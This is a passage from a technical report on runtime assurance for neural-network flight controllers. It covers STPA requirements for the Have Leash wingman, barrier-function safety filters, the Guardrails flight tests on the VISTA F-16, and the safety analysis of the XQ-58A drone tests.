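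Engineers can check the monitor's requirement more directly, because the EPM's limits are known numbers and they can test whether the RTA works at each corner of the range those limits define. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) describes a similar principle in a draft revision of an industry standard for RTA on uncrewed aircraft. Designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition where the complex controller will operate. If either is missing for a condition, they must build it or forbid operation in that condition. W2.1 requires this coverage but does not provide for shrinking the test range if the RTA cannot achieve it.

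W2.10 adds that the RTA must also stay inside the EPM's limits, so avoiding one hazard could conflict with avoiding another. Suppose the wingman can avoid the lead only by turning harder than the EPM allows. If the RTA commands the turn, the EPM may hand the aircraft to the pilot mid-turn. If the RTA stays within the limit, it has no safe command to send, and under W2.14 it should alert the pilot to its failure. Either way, the pilot receives the aircraft with little time left. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much margin the RTA needs to make such handovers rare, and how hard it would be to add the EPM's limits to the RTA. In a later simulation, reported in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a model of the VISTA with a filter that keeps its own commands within limits.

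Of the 44 requirements that apply inside the wingman, 24 depend in some way on the crew. They call for warnings to the pilot or engineer, give the pilot control, or state what the pilot must do or know.

### When the network goes silent

A filtering RTA needs a command to filter, so a silent network leaves it with no starting point. Switching RTA does not have this difficulty if its backup manoeuvre is independent of the network. The tables give four fallbacks, which would take effect in this order:

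1. **W1.2.** The network's component sends a default value when it has a fault. W1.3 requires a warning to the pilot.
2. **W2.3.** If nothing arrives, the RTA uses the network's last command as its starting point.
3. **W2.4.** If the network has never sent a command, the RTA assumes that the aircraft should maintain its present manoeuvre.
4. **W3.6.** If the RTA itself sends nothing, the selector switches to the safety pilot. W2.13 requires it to alert the pilot as well.

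The order makes sense because each fallback starts only when the earlier ones have produced no command, but the resulting manoeuvres can differ. Suppose both aircraft are in a left turn when the network fails, and its designers chose level flight as the default. If the network's component can still send the default, the wingman rolls level while the lead keeps turning. If the component has failed completely, the RTA works from the old command and the wingman continues to turn. The pilot has to deal with either response to what looks like the same fault.

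In an intermediate case, the component might send its default once and then stop sending commands, which would make the default the "last command" that the RTA uses from then on. W1.2 does not specify the default. Using the same rule as W2.4, to maintain the present manoeuvre, would remove much of the disagreement.

A more serious problem is that W2.3 has no time limit. While the RTA keeps working from an old command, the selector receives a normal signal, so W3.6 never takes effect. The wingman can keep turning on an outdated command, and the RTA will intervene only for the lead or the geofence. The warning in W1.3 travels over W13, which comes from the network that has just failed. The RTA can report a data dropout over its own status signal, W7, but neither W2.3 nor W2.4 requires it to do so here.

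A time limit would fix most of this. After a set number of cycles without a command, the RTA could warn the pilot over W7 and send the selector an error signal. Hobbs and colleagues already require the selector to hand control to the pilot when it receives such a signal.

The handover in W3.6 could still confuse the crew. The selector normally follows the EPM's instructions, but here it switches on its own, and the control structure has no signal to notify the EPM. The EPM's display could show the network and RTA in control while the selector's display shows the pilot in control. On both candidate aircraft, the selector and EPM belong to one existing system, which may keep them consistent. No row in the tables covers this case.

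### When a position report is wrong

Suppose a failing sensor makes the lead appear farther away than it is. RL1.5.11 requires the lead to check its position before sending it, and the wingman to check it on arrival. Under W2.2, the RTA then compares the input with recent history and with what the aircraft can do. If the input is unreasonable, the RTA alerts the pilot that it has failed.

These checks work best on errors that imply impossible motion. A jump of 300 feet in a tenth of a second implies a speed of 3,000 feet per second, which neither aircraft can reach. An error that grows by 3 feet per second also reaches 300 feet after 100 seconds, but it looks like ordinary movement between two aircraft. The lead's report also contains a marker for invalid data, but RL1.5.32 covers the case where that marker is wrong too.

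Once the error has passed the checks, both the network and the RTA use the wrong positions. The soft constraint on tail and nose separation uses the same positions, so it provides no independent warning. W4.1 relies on the safety pilot's view of the lead aircraft.

W4.1 also relies on the pilot for the geofence, but the view from the cockpit is less useful there. If the error is in the wingman's own position, the lead may look where it should be while both aircraft approach the boundary. The boundary is a line on a map, so the pilot has to recognise it from landmarks. The ground station can warn the pilot by radio, but in this control structure it receives the position that the wingman itself reports.

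### Without a pilot aboard

An uncrewed aircraft needs another way to detect a false report that looks plausible. The draft standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe includes an Input Manager, a component that checks data for consistency before the monitor uses them. Unlike W2.2, the draft standard requires this component to meet the same standard of assurance as the monitor. The check also needs another measurement to compare with the report. For a wingman, the nearest substitute for the window would probably be a camera or radar that measures the distance to the lead directly.

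*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) presents a filter for aircraft whose sensors may disagree because an attacker has falsified some of them. The filter takes the set of all states that remain plausible, enlarges it to allow for noise in the uncompromised sensors, and applies a barrier function to the enlarged set. Its guarantee covers only noise within the assumed bounds. The researchers tested it on a drone in simulation and in experiments. Have Leash assumes no attackers, but a broken sensor can mislead the RTA in much the same way.

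In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) asked whether a safeguard should correct a neural network's commands or its inputs. They simulated about 65 small delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes, with a network trained on accurate positions controlling their speeds. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the satellite navigation data to make dangerous encounters look safe.

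Both safeguards first calculated the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions and an assumed maximum error. With the largest error in the study, each drone could be up to 60 metres from its reported position along each axis. Two drones reported 200 metres apart on one axis might therefore be only 80 metres apart, less than the required 100 metres.

One safeguard used this worst case to filter the network's commands with a barrier function, as a filtering RTA does, but it made almost no difference to safety. The other gave the worst-case positions to the network and let it choose the response, which reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%. Zongo and Wei conclude that a network that has learned to avoid traffic may do better with corrected information than with a hand-designed rule that overrides it.

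This doesn't justify removing a wingman's filter. The command filter in the study looked one second ahead and could only hold a drone's speed or change it in steps of about 2.6 metres per second. It could not make the drone turn or climb. Its performance also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the barrier function. Correcting the network's input doesn't guarantee a safe command. It could also cause trouble in formation flight, because a wingman's target position is defined relative to the lead, and moving the lead in the network's input moves the target as well.

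A wingman could combine the two corrections by giving the worst-case position to both its network and its RTA. Both corrections would still depend on the assumed maximum error, and the error of a sensor that drifts without limit will eventually exceed any maximum.

The pilot must find the fault and then choose a response. Many of the Have Leash requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that writing those plans is a substantial task that will generate further requirements. Ancel et al. (2024) describe a NASA flight-test architecture in which software does some of the pilot's work. Onboard monitors assess risks such as loss of navigation or of the control link. An independent function then ranks the available contingencies and triggers a manoeuvre, either automatically or through a pilot. This software could choose the response instead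 of the pilot in many foreseen cases, but it needs reliable information about the fault.

### Changes to the design

Besides the six extra signals in the control structure, the analysis identified a problem with changing the geofence during the flight, which the safety pilot or engineer may have to do as range conditions change. A new boundary could leave the wingman outside the permitted area, or so close to the edge that no manoeuvre could keep it inside. The RTA could not prevent a violation in either case.

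Hobbs and colleagues therefore added a validity check. Before a test begins, the system must confirm that the wingman is far enough from both the geofence and the lead for the RTA to protect it. The team debated putting the check in the RTA but chose the crew's interface, so that the pilot learns of a problem before the new values reach the RTA. They also recorded a previously unstated assumption that the safety pilot will be flying whenever the geofence changes.

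W2.15 deals with a similar danger, that the crew might turn the RTA off during a flight, break a limit and then turn it on again. The interface must check for a violation and alert the crew before they turn the RTA back on. As written, the check covers only limits the wingman is already violating. A wingman 500 feet inside the geofence and flying straight at it at 500 feet per second has not violated a limit, but it is already outside the safe set and will cross the boundary in one second. The warning should use the same test as the validity check, which is whether the RTA can still prevent a violation.

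### Gaps in the tables

Hobbs and colleagues state in their summary of the RTA requirements that the RTA must activate only when necessary. However, none of the 16 numbered requirements on W2 contains this rule, and no UCA leads to it. The tables include needless action by the pilot and by the EPM, and link both to H6 (failure to carry out the planned operations), so the omission for the RTA looks like an oversight.

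The missing UCA is that the RTA changes the network's command when the original command would have kept the wingman safe. Noise that makes the lead seem closer than it is could cause this. The change could spoil the test, and an unexpected turn near another aircraft could endanger people.

The wingman tables contain no UCA for an action that lasts too long or ends too soon, although Hobbs and colleagues include duration in their list of UCA types. The RTA could stop steering away while the wingman is still closing on the lead, or continue after the danger has passed. Because the RTA calculates a new command in each cycle, an analyst could treat stopping early as a missing command, which the tables cover. Stopping late would still be an unnecessary intervention, and the tables have no row for that.

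Several signals have no table of their own, including W7, which shows the pilot the state of the RTA, W9, which carries the pilot's request for control, and W12, which carries the crew's settings to the RTA. W2.2 relies on W7 to report a failed RTA, but no UCA covers the case where W7 shows a failed RTA as active. A pilot who trusted that display might wait for an intervention that never comes. The written summary confusingly routes the failure warning over W12, which runs in the opposite direction.

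Other errors suggest that the analysts copied rows and did not finish editing them. For example, RL1.5.22 requires the lead to report an invalid orientation rate if it finds an unreasonable fuel reading. The UCA for a network that produces no output lists no hazard.

A more important weakness is that some UCAs describe the outcome and omit the context. One example is that the network gives a command that would cause a loss of separation. The *STPA Handbook* warns against this form because it makes requirements and scenarios hard to derive. A more useful UCA would be that the network commands a turn towards the lead while the wingman is already at the minimum distance. Engineers could simulate that condition and make sure the network's training includes it.

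The analysis also leaves several values for designers to set. Hobbs and colleagues accept that no RTA will be perfect, so designers must decide how often it may miss an unsafe command and how often it may correct a safe one. A larger safety margin should reduce misses but will usually cause more false alarms. Until designers set both rates, a tester cannot decide whether an RTA has activated only when necessary. Designers must also decide how often the RTA runs and how much noise and delay it must tolerate.

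### The planned assurance case

Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their results in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents part of such an argument for a neural network inside a filtering RTA. Several members of the Have Leash team helped write it for MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, which assume that engineers can verify the controller directly.

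Without RTA, the argument runs from verified properties of the controller and the vehicle to a safe aircraft. Rowanhill and colleagues replace this with

C′ and R and V′, therefore safety,

where C′ is a simpler set of controller properties, R is the set of RTA properties, and V′ is a simpler set of vehicle properties. Engineers have to verify all three sets.

The argument addresses two criteria that would otherwise be impractical to meet for a complex network. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all the functions of the control system. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards. The argument only partly satisfies 14.3.3 because it covers only the hazards that the RTA's constraints prevent, which in Have Leash are mainly collisions with the lead aircraft and departures from the permitted airspace.

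The argument relies on induction from one cycle to the next. If the aircraft satisfies the barrier functions now, the RTA can find a command that satisfies them in the next cycle, for as long as the network and RTA remain in uninterrupted control. The aircraft must therefore be in a safe state every time the crew switches the RTA on. The validity check and W2.15 are meant to ensure this, but the weakness in W2.15 would undermine that assurance.

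Rowanhill and colleagues list more than 50 items of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulations and expert reviews. The STPA tables count as one item and support the claim that the engineers derived the safety requirements properly. The paper leaves out the argument about failures and faults, on the grounds that the handbook's standard verification methods apply to them. Most of the Have Leash tables deal with such faults, so the published argument does not establish how long an RTA may keep using the last command from a network that has stopped sending them.

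## From safety constraint to runtime filter: flight tests on the VISTA F-16

A safety constraint from STPA is a sentence, such as "the aircraft must keep the minimum separation from other aircraft". Engineers have to turn it into a formula that a filtering RTA can evaluate many times a second, which means making several choices that the sentence leaves open. The VISTA, one of the two candidate aircraft for Have Leash, has since flown with a barrier-function filter that supervised a human pilot. On other flights, learned agents have steered it under an older switching monitor.

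### From a sentence to a command

Hobbs and colleagues describe the mathematics of the filter they planned. A simplified example, with illustrative numbers rather than flight-test data, shows how it works. A wingman approaches the lead from directly behind while the lead holds its speed, and the network controls only how fast the gap closes. The gap d is 800 feet, the minimum is 500 feet, and the closing speed v is 100 feet per second. Braking can reduce the closing speed by at most 20 feet per second every second (a = 20 ft/s²).

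Engineers begin with a constraint function, which is zero or more whenever the aircraft satisfies the constraint. Here the function is d − 500, and its value is 300. The wingman is therefore far enough away now, but it may be closing too fast to stay that way. To stop closing, it needs a braking distance of v²/(2a) = 10,000/40 = 250 feet. Subtracting that distance gives the barrier function:

h = d − 500 − v²/(2a) = 800 − 500 − 250 = 50 feet.

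The safe set contains the states in which h is zero or more, and it is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraint. For example, at a gap of 800 feet and a closing speed of 120 feet per second, the wingman would need 360 feet to stop closing, so h would be −60. The gap would still satisfy the constraint, but the wingman could no longer avoid falling below the minimum.

The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. If it forbade every decrease in h, the wingman could hardly approach at all, so engineers let h fall at a rate that shrinks as h nears zero. This is the barrier condition:

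dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The term dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The designers choose the function α (alpha), which must be zero when h is zero and increase with h. With α(h) = 0.5h, h may currently fall by no more than 25 feet per second.

The command u is the closing acceleration, which is negative when the wingman brakes. The gap shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −100 − 5u.

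The condition becomes −100 − 5u ≥ −25, which means that u may be at most −15 ft/s². The filter then picks the allowed command nearest to the network's own command, u_net:

minimise (u − u_net)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the network commands 0, the filter changes the command to −15, but it leaves a command of −17 unchanged. If the network keeps commanding 0, the required braking rises to just under 18 ft/s² and then falls, and the gap settles towards 500 feet.

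A real aircraft has more variables. Engineers write x for the list of state variables and u for the list of commands, and they model the motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The term f(x) is the change that would occur with every command at zero, and g(x) is the effect of the commands. The gradient ∇h lists how strongly h depends on each state variable. The barrier condition is then

∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h) ≥ 0,

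and the filter minimises ‖u − u_net‖², the squared distance between the two lists of commands. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared quantity under conditions that are linear in u. Each further constraint, such as a geofence, adds one more condition.

### What the designers still have to choose

α determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = 2h instead of 0.5h, h could fall at up to 100 feet per second, and the network's command of 0 would pass unchanged. The quadratic program finds the smallest correction for a given α, but this does not mean that a correction was necessary at that moment. In the example, the wingman could have coasted for another half second before full braking became its only safe option.

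The same half second limits the delay that the filter can tolerate, because a wingman coasting at 100 feet per second uses up its 50-foot margin in that time.

The formula also depends on the measured gap. Suppose the sensors read 800 feet when the true gap is 700. The true h is −50, so even immediate full braking would bring the wingman to 450 feet, below the minimum. The filter still calculates h = 50, which indicates that the wingman is safe, and commands the gentler braking from the example. This brings the measured gap to about 500 feet, when the true gap is about 400.

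Designers also have to choose h itself, which is much harder for an aircraft than for this one-dimensional wingman. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* presents simulations of three filters for separation and geofencing. The first used an h that depended on position and velocity but not on roll. It could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but not bank it, so it avoided another aircraft by accelerating and climbing. When the aircraft approached a vertical geofence, the filter commanded it to slow down and stop in the air.

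The model contained no minimum flying speed, so the filter kept satisfying the barrier condition even as speed fell to zero. Unlike the constraint "do not leave the allowable airspace", a hazard list that included loss of control would have exposed this problem.

The second filter used backstepping, a technique in which designers work out a safe turning rate and then include the roll needed to achieve it in the barrier function. This filter could turn away from the fence. The third left out the detailed flight model and sent a safe velocity to the aircraft's existing controller. It was simpler but required larger control inputs, and it avoided the other aircraft by slowing down and turning rather than climbing.

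All three avoided the other aircraft, but a safety pilot would see quite different manoeuvres. In Have Leash, a filter that climbs to avoid a collision could make the pilot lose sight of the lead aircraft.

When several constraints apply, the filter combines their margins into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest margin. It can then use a direct formula instead of running an optimisation every cycle, but it becomes more cautious. With three constraints and the smoothing value used in the simulations, the combined margin can be up to 157 metres below the smallest margin. The constraints must also be compatible. The researchers describe the general conditions for a valid combination as an open problem, so an analyst who derives two reasonable constraints from STPA cannot assume that one filter can satisfy both.

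### A network and a filter in simulation

The researchers also applied the backstepping filter to a neural network's commands in a more detailed simulation of the VISTA, using a model built from flight-test data. They had trained the network by reinforcement learning to fly level at a given altitude, heading and speed. It commanded engine power, roll rate and load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and its pilot in multiples of gravity (g). When the simulated VISTA headed towards another aircraft, the filter changed the network's commands so that the VISTA avoided it.

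This was one kind of encounter, and the guarantee has a gap because the mathematics allows the filter to give commands of any size. The commands stayed within reasonable limits because the researchers had tuned the filter until they did, and the simulation would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded its limits on load, speed or control-surface movement. The gap matters in the one-dimensional example, where a wingman that could brake at only 15 ft/s² instead of 20 would have a braking distance of 333 feet, and h would be −33 instead of 50.

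*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports much smaller flight tests that also combined a network with a barrier-function filter. Researchers flew laboratory quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) that imitated the motion of spacecraft. A network trained by reinforcement learning gave the commands, and the filter corrected them.

### Guardrails

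*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for the VISTA, called Guardrails, that respects limits on its commands from the start. It relies on a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can certainly perform, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude in whichever direction is shorter. Turning round keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace, and holding altitude keeps it between a floor and a ceiling.

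The system repeatedly forecasts this turn from the aircraft's present state and calculates

h_I = the smaller of (the least value of h during the turn) and (h_b at the end of the turn).

In this formula, h measures how well the aircraft stays within its limits, and h_b is zero or more once the aircraft has completed the turn. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft is in the implicit safe set. The set is "implicit" because nobody maps its boundary in advance, and the computer only has to check whether the current state is inside it. Auto GCAS uses a forecast of its recovery in a similar way.

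A level turn shows how much smaller this set is than the permitted airspace. An aircraft in a level turn at bank angle φ has a load factor of 1/cos φ and a turn radius of V²/(g tan φ), where V is its speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. A 4 g limit restricts the bank to about 75.5 degrees, which gives a turn radius of about 3,700 feet at an illustrative speed of 400 knots. An aircraft flying at that speed straight toward a fence 3,000 feet away is still in the permitted airspace, but no level turn within the 4 g limit will keep it there.

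Guardrails does not solve a quadratic program. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I)).

The blending parameter λ (lambda) runs from almost 0, where the pilot has control, to 1, where the backup has it. The constant β (beta) sets how close to the edge of the safe set the backup begins to noticeably affect the command. When βh_I is 0.7, for example, λ is about one half, and the aircraft receives a command midway between the pilot's and the backup's. Singletary and colleagues chose blending because a quadratic program would need the gradient of h_I. Computing that gradient requires calculating how the entire forecast changes with each state variable, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables.

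A quadratic program leaves an allowed command unchanged even when the aircraft is close to a limit. In Guardrails, λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's current command, so even a safe command gets mixed with the backup turn near a limit. The pilot regains full control only as the aircraft's movement raises h_I.

### Fourteen scenarios in five flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios, many of them deliberate attempts to break the limits. They believe this was the first use of a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The tests covered these constraints:

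| Constraint | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed within both limits but rose and fell slightly while the pilot pushed against them |
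| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one case for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and the floor, again with slight excesses in load |

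Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, although the measured load exceeded its limit. Guardrails limited only the commanded load, on the assumption that the real load would follow the command smoothly and never overshoot, but the aircraft's response was more complicated. A margin on the command would probably have prevented the excess, and a better model of the response might have too.

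The load limit also restricted the other manoeuvres. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to fly along the fence. Level flight at that bank angle requires almost 3.9 g.

In the altitude test λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, as Singletary and colleagues had intended. This choice caused the slight bobbing near the limits, because as λ fluctuated the aircraft responded first to the pilot pushing towards the limit and then to the backup pushing away. A steeper blending function would reduce the motion but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also acted earlier than it needed to near the altitude floor.

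During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed and had no constraint against losing it, so this danger developed even though the system successfully enforced the limits it had. STPA is supposed to find this kind of omission. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

The filter's model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and sets the angle of attack and the sideslip to zero. Collision avoidance remains future work. It would need an evasive backup manoeuvre and a version of h that includes the distance to the other aircraft. These flights therefore did not address loss of separation, the first hazard in the Have Leash analysis.

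Singletary and colleagues write in their introduction that Guardrails supervises AI-based flight controllers as well as human pilots, but every result they report, both on the VISTA and in the earlier quadrotor flights, comes from a human pilot. They report no test with an AI controller, even in simulation.

A hostile pilot is a reasonable substitute for a network under the safety theorem, which covers any primary controller whose commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state. Most networks meet that condition. However, the bobbing came from the interaction between the pilot's corrections and the backup's. Flights with a human do not show how the aircraft would respond to a network, which can reverse its command many times a second.

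### Learned agents under the safety trips

The learned agents that have flown the VISTA had a different kind of monitor, the aircraft's "safety trips". According to The Air Current, these were proven in the late 1990s and check more than 200 limits. They are the VISTA's EPM and work as switching RTA, stabilising the aircraft before the safety pilot takes over. An older set of slides from the USAF Test Pilot School, *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, gives the permitted load as −2.44 to +6.8 g. If that range still applies, the slight excesses over 4 g in the Guardrails tests were well within it.

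Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He said the team deliberately did not change the trips when it prepared the aircraft for learned agents. This allowed the school to classify every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The first such flights took place in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flight tests with AI agents in control, some for its own programme and some for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four developers supplied agents for ACE, and that the agents flew against simulated opponents with a safety pilot aboard. The team met no major problems but found differences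 from the simulations. Shield AI, one of the developers, describes extensive training by reinforcement learning in *Autonomy for the World*, so its agent was probably a neural network.

In September 2023 the VISTA fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The crews began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights.

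Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it does not show how well the monitor worked. An automatic trip also returns control to the pilot, and Kohler does not say how many occurred. The trips would not necessarily have prevented a collision either, because the trip conditions Hobbs and colleagues list do not include a limit on distance to another aircraft.

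Separation between the aircraft seems to have depended on the agents' training and on the people in both cockpits. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the Defense Department described new ways to train and test agents for compliance with safety requirements, including collision avoidance, "in advance of formal verification methods".

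The trips provided the main practical benefit of runtime assurance. According to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, they let engineers change an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours, without a new airworthiness problem.

Later agents had harder tasks. Defense One (2026) reports that during the Have Remy test in late 2025, the VISTA's onboard AI responded to a simulated missile warning with an evasive manoeuvre, without pilot input. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* puts the number of test points at more than 100.

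In April 2026 an agent carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet over eight flights, in a test called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an infrared sensor on the VISTA tracked the T-38, and the agent used this live data to steer into position. The AI both locked onto the target and flew the aircraft, whereas in the earlier dogfights human operators had locked onto the target while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

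### The nearest thing to a combined flight

No published account confirms that a full-size aircraft has flown with both a neural-network controller and a barrier-function filter. The closest candidate is HAVE HOLIDAYS, which the Test Pilot School ran on the VISTA alongside HAVE HEAT. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the team installed an autonomous agent from an outside developer and tested "enhanced safety rules" that keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) adds that the agent's purpose was to evaluate these rules.

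That could describe either a learned controller inside a filter or a conventional autopilot with a switching monitor, because the Air Force has not published the type of agent or the method behind the rules. It also has not released results for the rules.

### Which requirements the evidence supports

STPA produces several kinds of requirement for a monitor. In Have Leash, the RTA must work throughout the permitted flight range, respond in time, leave safe commands alone and reject bad data. Proofs and flights support these requirements to different degrees:

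| Requirement | Mathematical proof | Guardrails flights |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible range | Covers the simplified aircraft model, with limited commands | Sampled it in 14 scenarios |
| Timing | Does not cover computing time or delays | Showed that delays were tolerable in those scenarios |
| Minimal intervention | Covers the quadratic program, for a chosen h and α | Revealed early action and bobbing |
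| Correct inputs | Assumes them | Did not test false data |

The proof for the feasible range depends on what happens after the backup manoeuvre. Guardrails treats a completed 180-degree turn as a safe ending, which is correct for a single straight fence because the aircraft can then fly away from it indefinitely. A test range has boundaries on every side, so an aircraft flying away from one will eventually reach another. Engineers would need a backup that can continue indefinitely, such as a level circle, to guarantee safety there permanently. Flight testers would also need to try the corners of the range, especially at high speed, because the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed.

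The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer updates its command in steps and the aircraft takes time to respond. In the one-dimensional example, each tenth of a second of delay reduces the margin by 10 feet. Once designers know the longest possible delay, they can add the corresponding distance to the minimum separation. Successful flights on the real aircraft show that the usual delay is acceptable, but the longest delay may not have occurred in those flights.

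Testers need a definition of minimal intervention before they can test for it. A quadratic program makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies its condition, but with a small α it may act long before there is any real danger. A time limit, like the one for nuisance-free recoveries by Auto GCAS, would give testers a number to check.

Neither the proof nor the flights address false inputs. HAVE HEAT showed that a learned agent can steer by live sensor data when the data are good. Its passive infrared sensor measures direction well but generally has to infer distance, which is a weakness for separation because distance is the main quantity in h.

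Testers could use Have Leash's simulated lead aircraft to test this danger directly. They could overstate the gap by 100 feet, as in the example, and record whether the wingman's data checks catch the error before the filter uses the wrong value. If the checks miss it, the wingman breaks the minimum separation without risking a collision, because the lead aircraft is simulated.

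## The XQ-58A drone: an analysis made before the first flight

In July 2023 the US Air Force let neural networks fly an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone made by Kratos. The Valkyrie carries nobody, whereas the Have Leash wingman had a safety pilot in its cockpit. Ryan Bowers, a flight test engineer in the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas of MIT had applied STPA to the test beforehand. The drone had already flown under conventional control, but Bowers and Thomas call this the first time that machine-learning agents (here, neural-network controllers trained for a flying task) flew a drone of the US military's largest class.

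### The flight of 25 July 2023

The Air Force Research Laboratory's own account, *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), describes a three-hour flight from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with an F-15E fighter from Bowers's squadron alongside. The laboratory's developers had prepared the agents with millions of hours of simulation, ten flights on the VISTA, trials on the drone's hardware and tests on the ground.

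King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that the flight covered standard aviation and navigation tasks and a demonstration of "safety guardrails". On 22 August the agents flew the drone again, this time against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. King confirms that the developers had trained the networks by deep reinforcement learning, which applies reinforcement learning to a neural network with many layers.

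Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the July mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". The flight shows that a team could operate the drone with all the layers in place. It is weaker evidence that each layer would have stopped a dangerous agent, because neither account reports that any layer had to stop one. Neither account mentions STPA.

### Protections in the aircraft, the agent and the procedures

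The agent receives the drone's state, its safety limits and information about outside objects such as other aircraft. It sends commands for load factor, roll rate and throttle. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes that had to be joined for the test. Each programme brought its own safeguards, and the test team added procedures.

| Where | Protection | What it does |
|---|---|---|
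| Aircraft | Envelope trips | Disable the agent if the drone exceeds a speed or altitude limit |
| Aircraft | Command limiters | Clip each command to a minimum and a maximum |
| Agent | Training in simulation | Teaches the agent to stay within the limits |
| Agent | Redundant envelope trips | Make the agent disable itself if the drone exceeds a limit |
| Procedures | Manual disabling | Lets the remote pilot disable the agent at any time |
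| Procedures | Abort limits | Oblige the crew to disable the agent when the drone exceeds any of them |
| Procedures | Briefings | Prepare the team for unsafe behaviour by the agent |

The envelope trips are a switching RTA, much like the EPM on the VISTA. The command limiters are a very crude filtering RTA, because they check the size of each command against fixed bounds without accounting for the aircraft's current state.

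Because the drone has no pilot aboard to take over when a trip disables the agent, it flies a scripted transition manoeuvre. It brings its roll and pitch to zero, steadies at its current speed and gives control to the remote pilot.

### Four people around one drone

The control structure contains four people, each with a different view of the flight. The test conductor directs the others by voice, starts and stops each planned trial, and keeps the drone away from weather and other traffic. The chase pilot flies nearby in a crewed aircraft and reports weather and traffic by radio. The remote pilot flies the drone whenever the agent does not, and turns "autonomy mode" on and off. The autonomy operator manages the agent, loading its task and disabling the agent if necessary.

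Below them, the diagram shows the agent, the automatic disabling mechanism, the command limiters, the transition manoeuvre and the drone's flight computer. The agent gets control only when the remote pilot has turned on autonomy mode, the agent has requested control and the flight computer has accepted the request. Autonomy mode can therefore be on while the agent is not flying the drone.

### An agent that could do anything at any time

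Bowers and Thomas worked in three sessions. The first took four days, including training in the method, and covered only the aircraft. The second took five days, again including training, and added the agent. The third took two days and added more detail about the agent.

Even in the last session, the analysts treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time". They asked whether the protections could handle whatever it did, and did not try to explain its decisions. The analysis covered the operation of the flight test rather than the internal design of the system.

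This removes the hardest part of the problem, which is working out why a network would command a hard roll. The analysis assumes that it eventually will. The results also still apply after retraining, provided the new version has the same three commands and the same connections to the aircraft. That suited this project, whose agents moved from navigation to simulated combat within a month.

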